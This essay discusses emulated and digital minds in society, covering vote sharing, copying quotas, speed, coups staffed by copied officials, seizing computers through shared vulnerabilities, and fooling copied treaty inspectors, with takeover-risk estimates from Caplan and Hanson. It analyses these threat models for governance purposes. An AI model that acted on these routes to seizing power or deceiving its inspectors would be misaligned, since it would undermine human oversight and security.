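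Emulations could become super-beneficiaries through their numbers, their low cost of living or their speed. A single emulation running at 1,000 times human speed gains a thousand subjective years from one more calendar year of life, so a limit on copying would not reduce its claim to resources. The size of that claim depends on whether subjective time is the right measure, as Shulman and Bostrom believe and Mogensen doubts.

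They also discuss minds designed to be happier. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction that much. A designer could remove this imbalance, but an ordinary emulation would inherit it, and changing the emulation drastically might destroy the person.

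Speed gives nobody extra votes, but it makes it hard for fast and human-speed voters to share an election schedule. A four-year term, like a four-year prison sentence, could be measured by the clock or in subjective time. Four calendar years would be far too long for voters running at 1,000x, but four of their subjective years would pass in about a day and a half, so people at human speed would have to vote that often. A campaigner running at 1,000x who spent ten subjective minutes on each personal letter could write 144,000 letters in a day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that free speech may need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, just as campaign finance laws can restrict billionaires.

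### The price of each remedy

Shulman and Bostrom test rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for people in a similar position. If anyone could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would surely limit how many they could have. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think similar limits on digital minds may be acceptable.

| Remedy | What it would protect | Main cost |
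|---|---|---|
| A creator shares her one vote with her copies | elections | copies who have lived apart for decades still have only a fraction of a vote |
| Quotas on copying | elections, state payments and wages | less freedom to reproduce, and whoever sets the quotas shapes the electorate |
| A bond that covers each copy's needs | state payments | the rich can still buy votes |
| Less political power for illegal copies | elections | copies suffer for what their creators did |
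| Special rights for biological people | their income and property | emulations with human minds become second-class citizens |

If a person's copies had to share one vote, a thief could secretly make 999 copies of a political opponent and leave her with a thousandth of a vote. The law could ignore illegal copies when dividing the vote, but those copies would then have no vote.

The last remedy is the hardest to defend for emulations. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their material or origin. They allow different treatment for minds that differ greatly from ours, but say this exception does not cover emulations. They ask whether favouring humans over emulations would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

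"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" favors dividing resources so that both humans and digital minds do well. If digital super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a utilitarian who counts only total welfare would get 99.99% of what she wanted. Humans might still get more than 90% of what they wanted, because digital minds would create so much wealth. For the human share to equal everything people have today, the economy would have to become 10,000 times larger. That would take about 13 months if output doubled every month, about 25 years at 45% annual growth, and more than two centuries at 4.3%.

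Humans would also need the arrangement to last once they were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve it. With emulations, this could be done by copying people who already support it, without editing anyone's mind. But whoever chose those people could then settle future elections in advance.

Any rule on copying would have to be enforced inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society must be able to govern any hardware that could run a digital mind, and they compare this to protecting children from abuse at home. The inspector could itself be a digital mind that reported only whether it had found a crime and then forgot everything else it saw, like the auditor's copy that checks private records for fraud. But one country's limits might not last. Shulman expects countries with fewer restrictions to grow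 faster, which would pressure the others to drop their rules or leave them exposed to a stronger rival.

### Staffing a government with one person

A ruler needs many officials and soldiers, and some of them may refuse an order. Shulman argues that a superorganism could fill an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with billions of copies of one saved emulation, all with the same ideology. There might be one such official for every other resident. A government like this could ban weapons of mass destruction and protect a liberal constitution, or impose totalitarian rule that nobody could ever end.

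Copying alone would make such a government possible. Copied officials running at human speed would take as long as today's officials to seize power and reorganise a country, so opponents would have some time to respond. With speed alone, ten conspirators at 1,000x could plan for 11 subjective months in one night, but ten people can't occupy every government post. A group that had both speed and copies could plan overnight and start a copy of a planner in every post the next morning, each remembering the whole plan. To prevent coups, Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of any autonomous AI security force.

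Hardware would be the main obstacle to such a coup. At the efficiency of the record simulation, a million emulated officials running at human speed would draw 4 terawatts, more than all the world's power stations now generate on average. Even if they used a hundredth of that power, they would need 40 gigawatts, the output of about forty large nuclear reactors. Emulations could handle surveillance, administration and attacks on computers without bodies, but emulated police and soldiers would need robots, which would take factories time to build.

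A group could avoid some of these delays by stealing computers. If every machine it controlled could take over one more, a group with 1% of the world's computers would have 64% after six rounds. This would work only if the machines shared a weakness that nobody fixed in time. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think emulation is fairly safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, but likely to cause international instability if computing power is easy to steal.

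They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less sure it would help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would increase the initial number of emulations. The point about slow processors seems right as far as speed is concerned, since emulations that ran slower than people could not plan a coup overnight.

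### War and inspection

Shulman's imagined war, in which an attacker accepts losing 90% of its members because it can restart them, depends on copying rather than speed. Replacing nine-tenths of its computers takes 3.3 doublings of its economy, which is a little over three months if output doubles every month, but five years if it doubles every 18 months. A rival that escaped the war could do a great deal in five years. The attacker might recover faster by capturing computers. Bostrom and Shulman see this as a new reason for war, because a conqueror could replace a country's digital population and keep its machines working, whereas killing a country's people destroys its production.

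Hanson, writing in Extropy, sees no clear military consequences beyond those of cheap labour and sudden change. Whether attackers or defenders had the advantage would still depend on their weapons. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that punishments for self-sacrificing groups may have to target the group's goals or the people who created it. Defenders might also deter a group that didn't care about individual deaths by threatening to destroy the factories and saved states it needed to recover.

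Shulman thinks copies could also make treaties easier to enforce. Two countries that distrust each other would form joint inspection teams, with some copies loyal to each side. An open-source program would protect the teams from tampering, and each member could raise the alarm independently. The inspectors' messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they could search a military base without taking its secrets home.

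Using emulated inspectors is a promising idea, but it depends heavily on computer security. A country that managed to copy an inspector could test ways of fooling the copy until one worked, and the same trick would probably work on every other inspector started from the same saved state. Inspectors running at human speed also could not follow discussions in real time among residents running 1,000 times faster. If every resident had an inspector running at the same speed, half of all the computing power used to run minds would go to inspection.

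Shulman suggests that more countries could join such an arrangement until it became a single world authority. That authority could stop competition from forcing everyone to adopt changes to their minds that raised output but risked insanity. The arrangement would also help an authority with bad values to rule permanently. Hanson's doubts about unity in very large groups apply most strongly here, since the authority would have to unite many copy families with different aims.

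Speed makes it harder for any such arrangement to last. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of taking everything humans own. If a hundred generations pass in a calendar year, the chance that one of them does so is about 40%. At 10x human speed, a 25-year generation would take two and a half calendar years, so the yearly risk would be only 0.2%. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about wars and revolutions, and conclude that human security requires an extremely stable peace.

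Caplan's 40% assumes that the risk never falls. A system of property that had survived fifty generations might be safer than a new one, because people would have learned to rely on it. Hanson says he offered only a reasonable hope that humans would keep their wealth, and that he can say little about what happens after the emulation era's year or two. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, after a debate with Caplan, he wrote that he had meant to give at most a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate humankind within a year.

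To keep the peace, he advises letting emulations live and work among people and use the same laws and banks. He writes that short people don't revolt against tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because nobody knows which group would be targeted next. Neighbouring nations and segregated classes fight more often. He warns that especially heavy taxes on emulations, or laws that treat them as property, might be particularly unwise. Governments that limited copies' votes or income to protect biological people would therefore have to avoid turning emulations into a separate class with a reason to rebel.
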